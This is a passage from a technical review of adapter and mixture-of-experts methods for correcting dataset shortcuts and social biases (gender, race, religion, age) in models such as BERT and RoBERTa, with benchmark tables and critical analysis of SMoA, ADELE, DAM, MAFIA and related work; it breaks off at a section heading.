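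| ST | 72.43 | 70.37 | 71.05 | 70.11 | 72.45 |
| Average of the seven | 77.93 | 80.22 | 80.88 | 81.44 | 80.84 |
| MNLI | 87.44 | 85.06 | 86.50 | 85.15 | 87.87 |

SMoA has the highest average, 3.5 points above the uncorrected model. HANS alone accounts for 63% of that gain.

A single adapter also achieves most of the gain, and SMoA beats it by only 0.56 points. Most of this lead comes from IS-CS, where SMoA's 3.2-point advantage is about 21 of roughly 650 pairs. The single adapter does better on PI-CD, LI-LI and ST. The overall lead could easily be noise, since another group's five runs of RoBERTa-base on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.49 points in the average score. Liu and colleagues don't report how much their own results vary between runs. They also list the number of weights only for SMoA and the bare model, so it's unclear how much of any real advantage comes from extra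 weights rather than the gates.

LI-LI, LI-TS and ST have no matching training set in the second stage. Their combined average is 82.3 before the correction and 81.9 after it, so there is no sign of a general improvement in reasoning. The fall on ST is more surprising because two of its parts test overlap and negation words, which HANS and LLS were supposed to deal with. The model learned to handle HANS pairs, but this did not carry over to stress tests that trigger similar shortcuts in a different way.

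SMoA's accuracy on MNLI drops by 2.3 points, almost as much as with full tuning, although Liu and colleagues expected the frozen weights to preserve what the model had learned from MNLI. The new adapters still act on every input and can change any answer, even though the old weights stay intact. The drop disappears when SMoA trains on everything in a single stage. Accuracy on MNLI is then 87.87%, and the benchmark average is only 0.6 points lower than with two stages. The single stage looks better for a user who cares about ordinary inputs as well as adversarial ones.

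### Training against one bias at a time

Liu and colleagues also retrained the whole MNLI model on each adversarial set separately. They then let the three resulting models vote.

| Second-stage data | PI-CD | PI-SP | IS-SD | IS-CS | Average of all seven | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.87 | 79.51 | 71.53 | 71.80 | 77.93 | 87.44 |
| HARD | 75.04 | 85.98 | 74.67 | 74.39 | 79.06 | 83.91 |
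| HANS | 72.71 | 78.98 | 87.26 | 70.12 | 79.15 | 85.67 |
| LLS | 74.98 | 77.09 | 75.49 | 72.10 | 77.40 | 86.56 |
| Vote of the three models | 74.89 | 81.40 | 77.56 | 73.02 | 78.98 | 86.87 |

Training on HANS raises accuracy on IS-SD by 15.7 points but lowers it on the other three tests shown, by up to 3.2 points.

HARD improves accuracy by 6.5 points on PI-SP, whose pairs come from MNLI. On PI-CD, which has the same kind of bias but comes from SNLI, accuracy falls by 0.8 points. The PI-CD result is more precise because that set has about 3,200 pairs, while PI-SP has only about 370. The drop on PI-CD suggests that the model learned to handle MNLI's particular giveaway words and not hypothesis-only bias in general. SMoA shows the same pattern with RoBERTa, gaining 4.9 points on PI-SP and losing 0.4 on PI-CD.

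LLS barely helps with the bias it was built for. On IS-CS, the test for misleading words, it adds 0.3 points (about two pairs), while HARD adds 2.6. The overlap between the two biases probably explains part of this. LLS also contains no words tied to a label, so it only trains the model to predict without them. Many HARD pairs contain words tied to the wrong label, so training on them directly discourages the model from relying on such words.

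Liu and colleagues' first goal was to match the models tuned for one set. SMoA falls slightly short on PI-SP, where it scores 84.37% against 85.98% for the model tuned on HARD, and on IS-SD, where it scores 86.94% against 87.26% for the model tuned on HANS. It beats the LLS model on IS-CS by 5.6 points. Voting does much worse than SMoA, because two of the three models have had no training against any given bias and can outvote the third. Voting also does worse than full tuning on the mixed sets, which averages 80.22%, so a good part of SMoA's advantage over voting comes from mixing the data.

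### The comparison with generated data

Liu and colleagues also applied SMoA to BERT-base, mainly to compare it with earlier methods. The strongest of those methods, from *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022), changes only the training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large to generate new NLI examples, starting with a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis to fit both. They kept an example only if a strong NLI model predicted its label with high confidence.

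A filter then removes examples that would strengthen a known bias. It looks at single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, the overlap between the sentences, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. For each feature x and label l, it computes

z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n),

where n is the number of examples with the feature and p is the share of them that have label l. If a word occurs in 900 examples and 400 of them are contradictions, then p = 0.444 and z ≈ 7.1, far more than chance would produce. The filter builds up the new dataset batch by batch, recalculates z each time, and rejects examples that contain one of the most biased features for their label.

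At first, the generator copied the biases of its training data so closely that the filter rejected about 85% of its SNLI-style examples. Wu and colleagues then trained it further to lower the probability of the words that had caused the rejections. Their best version for the benchmark has 744,200 examples, nearly twice as many as MNLI. Ordinary BERT training on this data raised accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%. The data also combines well with other methods. Adding generated examples to MNLI raised the HANS accuracy of BERT trained with a product of experts from 63.4% to 68.8%.

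This table compares their method with SMoA. All figures except the average without IS-SD come from Liu and colleagues, who copied the ones for ordinary BERT and for generated data from earlier papers.

| Test | MNLI only | One adapter | SMoA | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 70.3 | 73.35 | 73.44 | 71.7 |
| PI-SP | 73.7 | 74.12 | 79.78 | 77.8 |
| IS-SD (HANS) | 53.5 | 83.75 | 88.41 | 66.9 |
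| IS-CS | 64.8 | 67.07 | 69.82 | 71.1 |
| LI-LI | 85.5 | 87.31 | 85.03 | 89.1 |
| LI-TS | 81.6 | 83.38 | 83.39 | 82.3 |
| ST | 69.2 | 67.15 | 66.91 | 69.3 |
| Average of the seven | 71.2 | 76.59 | 78.11 | 75.4 |
| Average without IS-SD | 74.2 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 83.07 | 83.41 | 82.7 |

SMoA's average is 2.7 points higher than that of Wu and colleagues' generated data, and Liu and colleagues conclude that SMoA performs better. But the comparison is uneven because SMoA trains on HANS pairs, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues, who assembled the benchmark in 2020, took IS-SD directly from HANS. Wu and colleagues' filter penalises overlap, but none of their training examples came from the HANS templates.

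Without IS-SD, SMoA averages 76.4 and generated data 76.9. The half-point difference is too small to rank the methods, since the full average for generated data has a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. The two methods are also close on RoBERTa-base, where both average about 80.5 without HANS. Generated data does better on the three tests without a matching SMoA training set, averaging 80.2, against 78.4 for SMoA and 78.8 for ordinary BERT.

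High accuracy on HANS is also unremarkable after training on HANS pairs. Liu and colleagues retrained all of BERT's weights on the same mixture of adversarial sets, without adapters, and the model scored 85.8% on IS-SD, only 2.6 points below SMoA.

The size of SMoA's gain depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues compare it with a BERT model that Wu and colleagues trained, which scored 53.5% on IS-SD, 34.9 points below SMoA. In the original benchmark study, the same type of model scored 63.8%, which reduces the gain to 24.6 points. The fairest comparison would have been with Liu and colleagues' own BERT before they added the adapters, but they did not report its score.

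Both methods need somebody to name the biases beforehand. Training the data generator takes about 24 hours and sampling from it takes about 35 hours for each dataset, on one A100 processor. Anyone can then train an ordinary model on the generated data, and it runs no slower than before. The benefit seems to be smaller for stronger models. Generated data raised the benchmark average by 4.2 points for BERT-base but by only 0.9 for RoBERTa-large.

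### Paraphrase identification

In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues applied SMoA to paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The basic training set was QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora. Models trained on it tend to classify any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases, even "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris".

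The main adversarial set was PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. They created the pairs partly by swapping words and partly by translating sentences into another language and back. People then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. One part of PAWS is based on Quora questions and the other on Wikipedia. SMoA trained only on the Quora part, so the Wikipedia part tests whether the correction carries over to new text with the same bias.

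The other two training sets were APT, which contains paraphrases that share few words, and a version of LLS made from QQP. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-base.

| Second stage | PAWS, Quora | PAWS, Wikipedia | APT | LLS | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.14 | 47.11 | 69.94 | 91.49 | 91.47 |
| Full tuning | 89.66 | 81.36 | 77.16 | 88.41 | 88.19 |
| One adapter | 91.73 | 81.70 | 77.16 | 88.98 | 87.28 |
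| SMoA | 92.17 | 81.71 | 78.27 | 88.05 | 87.72 |

The correction carries over well to the Wikipedia part, where accuracy rises by 34.6 points although the training data contained no Wikipedia pairs. This is the best evidence of generalisation in the SMoA study, but it covers only the same word-order problem in new sentences, not other biases.

The mixture also contributes little to this transfer. SMoA scores 81.71% and one ordinary adapter scores 81.70%, a difference of about one pair in 8,000. Zhang and colleagues had already found this kind of transfer in 2019 with DIIN, a small network without adapters. Adding the Quora part of PAWS to DIIN's training data raised its area under the precision-recall curve on the Wikipedia part from 46.0 to 70.5, where 100 is perfect.

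SMoA's accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs fell by 3.75 points. This drop is avoidable, at least for BERT. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on QQP and PAWS together, its accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. As with NLI, training in two stages seems to cause the drop. The second stage includes no ordinary examples, so the training loss doesn't penalise errors on them.

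All three kinds of second-stage training lowered accuracy on LLS, including SMoA, whose training mixture contained LLS pairs. Liu and colleagues suspect that QQP has little single-word bias, which would make the LLS test set much like the ordinary one.

### Do the sub-adapters specialise?

Liu and colleagues conclude that each sub-adapter can learn to handle a specific bias. As evidence, they recorded how often each sub-adapter was among the gate's top two in each layer on each test set, then calculated how strongly these frequencies correlate between test sets.

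The choices were nearly identical for all test sets in the lower layers but differed in the last layer. The correlation was 0.9 between PI-CD and PI-SP, which both target hypothesis-only bias, and −0.23 between HANS and the negation stress test.

The pattern fits the idea of specialisation, and PI-CD and PI-SP come from different datasets, so their similarity isn't simply due to a shared source. But each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, one pair per sub-adapter. With so few, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.88 to count as statistically significant. The benchmark's ten separate test sets also form 45 pairs, so one correlation of 0.9 would not be surprising even if the choices had nothing to do with bias.

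Similar choices also have a simpler explanation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) note in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a typical gate is a linear function. If P is the gate's matrix and h₁ and h₂ are two input vectors, their scores differ by P(h₁ − h₂), which must be small when the vectors are close together. The gate therefore chooses similar experts for similar inputs, whatever those experts have learned. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter bound on this difference and confirm the pattern in five large pretrained models.

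SMoA's gates are linear too, and even a gate with random weights would tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. HANS consists of short sentences from templates, while the negation stress test adds an irrelevant phrase to MNLI's more varied sentences, so the gates may be separating kinds of text instead of kinds of bias. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by computing the same correlations with random gates.

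A more direct test would be to remove sub-adapters. If one of them handles overlap bias, removing it should lower accuracy on HANS more than removing another sub-adapter at random, and leave accuracy on the other tests mostly unchanged. This is easy to do in SMoA because setting a sub-adapter's score to −∞ switches it off without retraining. Liu and colleagues don't report this experiment.

One would also have to decide which sub-adapters to remove. Each of the 24 groups has its own gate and its own five sub-adapters, and nothing links the third sub-adapter in one group to the third in another. If a module for a single bias exists, it probably consists of several sub-adapters spread over many groups.

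Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a test of this kind on Command A+, an open language model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. They used routing data to pick six groups of 16 experts that seemed to belong to a language or a skill, and fixed their predictions before removing any experts. A group counted as specialised if removing it harmed its own subject more than removing random groups of the same size did, and harmed every other subject at most a third as much as its own.

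Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Without it, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose sixfold on Arabic and about 1.5-fold on English, the next most affected language. Removing the groups for Spanish, Chinese, mathematics or code also hurt performance on their own subjects, but the damage spread too far or the result depended on how it was measured. Salomone and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses its experts doesn't reveal whether they are specialised, and SMoA's evidence consists entirely of such usage measurements.

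In *Sparser Mixture-of-Adapters with Cross-Layer Generalization*, Li and Zhou (2025) trained a mixture of LoRA adapters and then removed adapters at random. Removing 80% of them in every layer changed average accuracy on eight question-answering datasets by 0.04 points, while removing all of them lowered it by 22.4 points. The model needed some adapters, but almost any 20% of them were enough, so the adapters had hardly specialised.

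Specialisation is possible, however. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested the effect of switching off single experts in a different type of mixture. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert associated with medical contexts cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. The correlations don't show whether SMoA's sub-adapters behave like this or like Li and Zhou's interchangeable ones.

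### Speed and new biases

SMoA trains few weights but is slow to run. On one A100 processor, a forward pass (computing the answer for one batch of inputs) took 0.2356 seconds with SMoA, 2.73 times as long as the 0.0863 seconds it took without it. Running three copies of the plain model one after another would take about 0.26 seconds, so SMoA is only about 9% faster than the three-model ensemble it was meant to improve on. It mainly saves memory, since it stores 129 million weights instead of the ensemble's 374 million.

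The arithmetic should add little time, because the gates and the two active sub-adapters in each group have about 1.9 million weights in total, or 1.5% of the size of the base model. Most of the delay probably comes from running many small operations in sequence, and a better implementation might reduce it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SMoA is slower and needs retraining for each new type of bias. Under their rule, a fourth adversarial set would increase each group from five sub-adapters to seven, and every gate would need two more outputs. One could keep the old sub-adapters and train only the new ones, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and new gates might send old inputs to different sub-adapters.

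### Later work

SMoA seems to have no published replication or direct successor. Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't link to any code, which makes replication harder. Li and Zhou's "Sparser MoA" is also abbreviated SMOA, but only by coincidence, and it doesn't address dataset bias. It lets all the layers of a model share one pool of adapters, which reduces redundancy when the model trains on many tasks.

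The closest later method is probably Honda and colleagues' gated mixture, which also targets shortcuts in NLI and paraphrase identification. Their experts are 5 to 15 separate output modules on BERT rather than adapters. Each module predicts the label, and a gate weights the predictions. They train on no adversarial data. Instead, a training penalty pushes the gate toward using different experts for different inputs, which is meant to make each expert rely on different clues.

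At test time they ignore the gate. One option is to average all the experts equally. A more cautious option takes the lowest probability any expert gives each label and picks the label for which this is highest, so one very confident expert can't make a label win by itself. Suppose one expert relies on overlap and gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, while another gives 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Averaging picks entailment, at 0.475. The lowest probabilities are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.02, so the cautious option picks neutral.

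The cautious rule raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 55.2% to 67.2%, and on PAWS from 36.7% to 55.7%. These gains are much smaller than SMoA's but better evidence of generalisation, because Honda and colleagues did not use either set to train the model or choose settings. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4.6 points on HANS and 8.5 on PAWS. But accuracy on ordinary data fell from 84.4% to 81.0% for MNLI and from 91.5% to 83.8% for QQP.

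Keeping the gate avoids this loss, and its choices may help indicate when to apply the cautious rule. They were far more similar across inputs on HANS than on MNLI, and measuring this similarity requires no labels. A system could in principle apply the rule only to unusual batches of inputs. But for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the similarity was slightly lower on the adversarial sets than on ordinary data, so the signal may not work for every kind of bias.

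## Separate adapters for gender, race and other social biases

SMoA trains all its adapters together, and its gates determine any specialization among them. Research on social bias explicitly assigns each bias its own correcting adapter, then combines the adapters in a second step.

A social bias in a language model is a stereotyped association with a group of people, such as a stronger link between "doctor" and men than between "doctor" and women. Models mostly learn these associations from general text, before training on a specific task. A dataset bias predicts a task's label, so researchers can test for it by measuring accuracy on an adversarial set. Because a social bias often doesn't predict a label, they instead check whether the output changes when they swap one group for another, or whether a second classifier can recover a person's gender or race from the model's internal vectors.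 The two kinds of bias can coincide. For example, if an author's dialect correlates with the label in a set of tweets marked for hate speech, a classifier can use dialect as a shortcut.

### ADELE: an adapter trained on swapped text

ADELE, from *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš, 2021), corrects gender bias with bottleneck adapters in a frozen BERT. Each of BERT's 12 layers has one adapter of width 48, and the adapters have 884,736 weights in total. Lauscher and colleagues took a third of a corpus of Wikipedia and books and added copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, using 193 pairs such as "actor" and "actress". They then trained the adapters to predict hidden words in the resulting text, which had about 105 million sentences.

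Three of the tests for bias were:

- BEC-Pro, which measures how much more strongly the model links professions with male terms than with female ones.
- Bias-STS-B, which asks how similar "A man is walking" is to "A nurse is walking", repeats the question with "A woman is walking", and records the gap between the two scores.
- Bias-NLI, which has pairs such as "The woman bought a car" and "The physician bought a car". Neutral is always the right answer.

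| Model | BEC-Pro bias | Bias-STS-B gap | Neutral answers on Bias-NLI | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.33 | 0.313 | 1.0% | 84.77 |
| ADELE | 0.39 | 0.121 | 12.7% | 84.13 |
| ADELE with a task adapter | not reported | not reported | 55.7% | 81.30 |

ADELE reduced the bias on all three tests. On a fourth test, which compares how close male and female words are to words for science and art, ADELE overcorrected. BERT's score of 0.79 was not significantly different from zero, while ADELE's was −0.98, a significant bias in the opposite direction.

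The adapters also reduced bias in a language they weren't trained on. Lauscher and colleagues trained them on English text in a multilingual BERT, and bias on BEC-Pro fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German.

Fine-tuning on a task can undo the debiasing. For the second row of the table, Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, including the adapters, on MNLI. When they varied the amount of MNLI data, ADELE kept much of its advantage over BERT after 10,000 examples but lost most of it by 25,000. They call this "fairness forgetting". To prevent it, they froze BERT and the debiasing adapters and trained a new task adapter on top. The third row shows the results.

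It's unclear how much of the rise from 12.7% to 55.7% comes from preserving the debiasing adapters, because Lauscher and colleagues don't report results for a control with a task adapter on plain BERT. Training only a task adapter changes the model less than retraining all its weights, and this alone might produce more neutral answers.

ADELE is still available to practitioners through *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods.

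### Combining adapters by attention

Lauscher and colleagues suggested training a separate adapter for each bias and combining them as needed, but they tested only gender. Later designs combine the adapters with a method from *AdapterFusion* (Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues, 2020). Each adapter first trains separately on its own task. Then all the adapters stay frozen while a new fusion layer learns how to mix their outputs.

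Let h be the output of a layer's feed-forward block and zₙ the output of adapter n, both written as row vectors. The fusion layer has three trainable matrices, Q, K and V. It computes

sₙ = exp(hQ · zₙK) / Σⱼ exp(hQ · zⱼK),

o = Σₙ sₙ zₙV,

where sₙ is the weight of adapter n and o is the combined output. The weights are positive and add up to 1. V starts close to the identity matrix, so at first the layer passes on a weighted average of the adapters' outputs almost unchanged.

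SMoA's gate scores the adapters from the input alone, and only the two with the highest scores run. Fusion calculates its scores from the adapters' outputs, so every adapter must run on every input. It also gives every adapter a nonzero weight. With vectors of width 768, the three matrices in a fusion layer have 1,769,472 parameters, 24 times as many as ADELE's adapter has in the same layer.

In its original use, fusion raised average accuracy on 16 language tasks to 77.3%, compared with 76.1% for separate adapters and 75.5% for full fine-tuning. Three small datasets account for more than four-fifths of the gain over separate adapters, and there was no gain on MNLI. It is therefore not surprising if fusion improves accuracy on a small task, whatever the adapters contain.

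### DAM: one adversarial adapter per attribute

Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, use fusion to hide personal attributes such as gender. Their method, DAM (Debiasing with Adapter Modules), trains in three steps while BERT stays frozen:

- A task adapter learns the task, for example predicting a person's occupation from a biography.
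- One debiasing adapter per attribute trains against a classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the model's output. The classifier learns normally, but the gradient changes sign before it reaches the adapter, so the adapter learns to make the classifier fail.
- All the adapters freeze, and the fusion layer trains on the sum of the task loss and the debiasing losses.

Kumar and colleagues tested DAM on three datasets. BIOS has about 430,000 biographies with 28 occupations, and the attribute to hide is gender. FDCL18 has about 62,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, and the attribute to hide is the author's race, which another model predicted from dialect. PAN16 has about 200,000 tweets. The task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and the attributes to hide are the author's gender and age group.

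To measure bias, they froze each finished model and trained new classifiers, called attackers, to recover the attribute from the model's output vector. The table gives BERT-base's task accuracy and the best attacker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on each group. An attacker that learned nothing would score 50% for gender or race and 20% for the five age groups.

| Model | BIOS task | Gender | FDCL18 task | Race | PAN16 task | Gender | Age |
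|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.07 | 67.15 | 84.83 | 95.87 | 92.17 | 71.10 | 42.29 |
| Full fine-tuning, debiased | 84.21 | 58.35 | 84.15 | 72.95 | 92.39 | 51.96 | 27.43 |
| One adapter | 84.84 | 67.80 | 82.25 | 95.89 | 92.34 | 70.00 | 42.93 |
| One adapter, debiased | 84.40 | 60.94 | 83.30 | 77.97 | 89.91 | 52.92 | 21.79 |
| DAM | 84.86 | 58.93 | 84.76 | 73.54 | 92.44 | 51.58 | 21.95 |

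DAM hides the attributes about as well as debiased full fine-tuning and keeps the task accuracy of ordinary training. It does better on age, but full fine-tuning's results on age varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three runs. On the hate-speech data, the attacker still recovers race 73.5% of the time, so a lot of information about race remains.

DAM is 0.5 to 2.5 points more accurate on the tasks than a single debiased adapter and usually reveals less about protected attributes. This is some support for separate adapters, but DAM also trains 24.8 million weights, compared with 4.4 million for the single adapter.

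The fusion layer may be doing much of the debiasing itself. On a sample of test inputs, it gave the task adapter a weight close to 1 and the debiasing adapters weights only slightly above 0, yet the combined output revealed much less about protected attributes than the task adapter's output did. The fusion layer trains directly on the debiasing losses, and its matrix V can transform the task adapter's output. It would also have the capacity, since standard fusion layers throughout BERT-base have about 21.2 million parameters, or 86% of DAM's total. Fusing the task adapter with untrained debiasing adapters would show how much the fusion layer does on its own, but Kumar and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

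All the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work as well on data from other distributions. They also note that hiding an attribute doesn't ensure that the model works equally well for every group.

### What removing the adapters restores

Kumar and colleagues want users to be able to turn off the bias correction. A search engine should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO, but it may need gender to answer a question about early signs of pregnancy.

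The DAM paper points out that removing the debiasing adapters returns the model to its original state. This follows from the design, because neither BERT nor the task adapter changes after the first step. The restored model is BERT with a task adapter, not a fully fine-tuned BERT. The two score nearly the same on BIOS, but on the hate-speech data the restored model scores 82.25% and the fully fine-tuned one 84.83%. Removing the debiasing adapters also brings back the bias, and on BIOS the attacker's accuracy rises from 58.93% back to 67.80%.

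Removing ADELE's adapters restores the original BERT only if nobody has fine-tuned the whole model in the meantime. Full fine-tuning on MNLI, for example, changes BERT's own weights as well as the adapters.

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) offer a way to keep the fully fine-tuned model in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*. They first fine-tune all of BERT and freeze it, including its output layer. They then learn changes to at most 1% of the weights for each attribute. If θ is the model's weights and δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes for two attributes, a user can run the model with θ, θ + δ₁, θ + δ₂ or θ + δ₁ + δ₂. Subtracting the changes restores the fine-tuned model exactly.

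This is a cleaner test of whether separately trained corrections combine, because no fusion layer needs training after the modules are finished. The table shows the results on PAN16 with adversarial training.

| Weights in use | Task accuracy | Gender attacker | Age attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 93.5 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| With the gender module | 93.7 | 57.0 | 45.4 |
| With the age module | 93.7 | 63.7 | 31.7 |
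| With both modules | 92.3 | 57.7 | 32.0 |
| One module trained for both | 93.6 | 52.6 | 30.9 |

Used together, the two modules hide each attribute about as well as the module made for that attribute alone, but task accuracy drops by about one point. A single module trained for both attributes does better still, so the benefit of separate modules here is flexibility. Hauzenberger and colleagues caution that they tested only one dataset with two attributes.

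*Acmite* (2026) describes an automatic rule for deciding when to apply a gender adapter. The system compares the input's vector with those of stored stereotype concepts and turns the adapter on if the highest cosine similarity reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the frozen base model alone. The rule avoids unnecessary changes to unrelated tasks, but a stereotype unlike any stored concept could go uncorrected.

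### MAFIA: four fused adapters

In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to gender, race, religion and profession. They trained a separate ADELE-style adapter for each bias on Wikipedia text with swapped terms. To find more terms to swap, they collected words from Wikidata, a public database, and asked a language model to supply a counterpart for each. This gave 156 pairs for race and 86 for religion, compared with 7 and 6 in an earlier study. Some pairs have little to do with the bias; the list for race, for example, includes "knife" and "spoon".

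For each task, a fusion layer combines the four frozen adapters, and a new task adapter sits on top. Unlike DAM, MAFIA trains the fusion layer and the task adapter only on the task. This stage has no penalty for bias, so any correction has to come from the frozen adapters.

This arrangement also makes adapters harder to remove on demand. Jain and colleagues expect product teams to add or remove adapters easily, but the task adapter is trained on the fused output of all four. Removing them restores the original BERT but requires a new task adapter. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the fusion layer is specific to each task.

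The main test was STS-B, in which a model rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Performance is the correlation with human ratings. The measure of bias extends Bias-STS-B to several groups, with 7 gender identities, 10 races and 11 religions. For k groups with scores s₁ to sₖ, it averages the absolute difference over all pairs:

Δ = (Σ_{i<j} |sᵢ − sⱼ|) / (k(k − 1)/2).

The table gives the results for BERT. All the models, including the first, use a task adapter.

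| Debiasing | Correlation | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Gender adapter | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Race adapter | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Religion adapter | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| One adapter for all biases | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| MAFIA | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

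MAFIA has the highest correlation and the smallest average gap, but Jain and colleagues don't compare it with full fine-tuning. Their baseline, with a correlation of 0.78, is probably weak, because Lauscher and colleagues' fully fine-tuned BERT reached 0.89 on STS-B's development set. However, the two studies may have used different parts of the data.

A model can also reduce the gaps by giving every sentence pair a similar score, and Jain and colleagues point out that the single adapters did this. In a sample of 1,000 STS-B pairs, the variance of the scores was 0.23 for BERT, 0.15 for MAFIA and only 0.02 with the race adapter. The standard deviation of MAFIA's scores was therefore about 19% lower than BERT's. If the gaps shrank in proportion, the average gap would fall from 0.11 to 0.09 without any real debiasing, which is half of MAFIA's improvement.

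Jain and colleagues multiply the correlation by 1 − Δ to balance fairness against performance, and call the result "useful fairness". This score can rise even when bias increases a lot. For XLM-R, a multilingual model, MAFIA raised the gender gap from 0.11 to 0.46 and the average gap from 0.13 to 0.22. Useful fairness still rose from 0.18 to 0.57 because the correlation went from 0.20 to 0.72.

### Biases without an adapter of their own

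Jain and colleagues also claim that MAFIA reduces bias on dimensions that none of its adapters covers. They tested this on Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on such data often flag harmless comments as toxic because they mention certain groups. The test covers nine groups, including people with a psychiatric or mental illness, whom none of the four adapters addresses.

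MAFIA improved the AUC by 1.33% on the 511 test comments that mention this group. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.) This was the smallest of the nine gains, and the others ranged from 1.63% to 3.93%. With so few comments, the gain could be noise. The AUC also measures only how well the classifier works within one group, so it doesn't show whether the classifier treats that group like the others. Since MAFIA improved on every group, a better classifier overall would explain the result.

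The largest gain was for comments about gay and lesbian people, although neither "gay" nor "lesbian" appears in the word pairs used to train the adapters. So the gains don't seem to depend much on which biases the adapters cover.

In the same study, Jain and colleagues also fused subsets of the four adapters, which provides a more direct test, though they don't present it as one. When three are fused, the gap for the bias whose adapter is left out shows whether the correction extends to that bias.

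| Bias without an adapter | BERT, no debiasing | BERT, other three fused | Multilingual BERT, no debiasing | Multilingual BERT, other three fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Race | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Religion | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The gap for the missing bias grew in five of the six cases, but fusing subsets often made the covered biases worse too. With BERT, seven of the ten subsets of two or three adapters had a larger average gap than the model without debiasing. Fusing gender and race raised the gender gap to 0.28. Because the results are so erratic and Jain and colleagues don't report variation between runs, it is hard to know whether the full set of four would succeed again in a second run.

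DAM shows more clearly that correcting for one attribute can affect another. On PAN16, training it only against gender lowered the age attacker's accuracy from 42.9% to 28.1%, and training it only against age lowered the gender attacker's from 70.0% to 59.2%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that gender and age are correlated in this dataset. If so, the effect would not extend to unrelated attributes or to data without that correlation.

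*Open-DeBias* (2025) trains five adapters, each on up to 500 question-answering examples about one category of bias, and a fusion layer to combine them. The language model stays frozen. The evaluation includes categories that were absent from training, which is a much better test of performance on unseen biases than a single extra group in Jigsaw.

However, separate modules may not be necessary. *BiasEdit* (2025) uses small editor networks to change a language model's weights. Training the editors on a mixture of gender, race and religion examples worked about as well as training them on one bias at a time.

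### Assigning experts to attributes

The fused designs run every adapter on every input. In *FairSMOE*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) return to a sparse gate, but for image classifiers. They replace the feed-forward block in the last layer with a set of experts and train the whole model. One of their datasets, ISIC2019, contains images of skin lesions, which the model should classify equally well across sex, age and body part.

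In initial tests for FairSMOE, an ordinary sparse gate sent inputs to mostly the same few experts regardless of the attribute. FairSMOE therefore adds a loss term that assigns each expert its own attributes, which SMoA does not do. It also gives an attribute more experts as long as this improves fairness, and trains part of the gate to ignore features that reveal the attributes.

With a small image model, FairSMOE raised accuracy on ISIC2019 from 74.49% with the ordinary gate to 77.25%. It also raised a fairness score, which is higher when predictions are equally good across groups, from 0.773 to 0.801. Removing either the new gate or the management of experts lost more than half of the fairness gain. The ordinary gate was a weak baseline, though, because Yang and colleagues trained it without the usual noise or penalty for uneven use of experts. They show that FairSMOE uses more of its experts,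 but they don't remove experts to check that each one handles its assigned attributes, and they don't test attributes left out of training.

*Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) similarly uses separate experts to counter shortcuts in models that take both images and text. One expert trains normally, one trains against misleading image cues, and one trains against misleading text cues. A learned gate chooses among them for each input.

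## Frozen adapters that carry the unwanted trait and are later removed

Unlike the adapters for social bias, which stay in the model, an absorbing adapter is used only during training. In the simplest version, researchers first train it on the undesired trait alone. They then freeze it and train a new task adapter alongside it on data that shows both the desired and the undesired trait. Finally, they remove the absorbing adapter.

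### Why the task adapter should learn less of the trait

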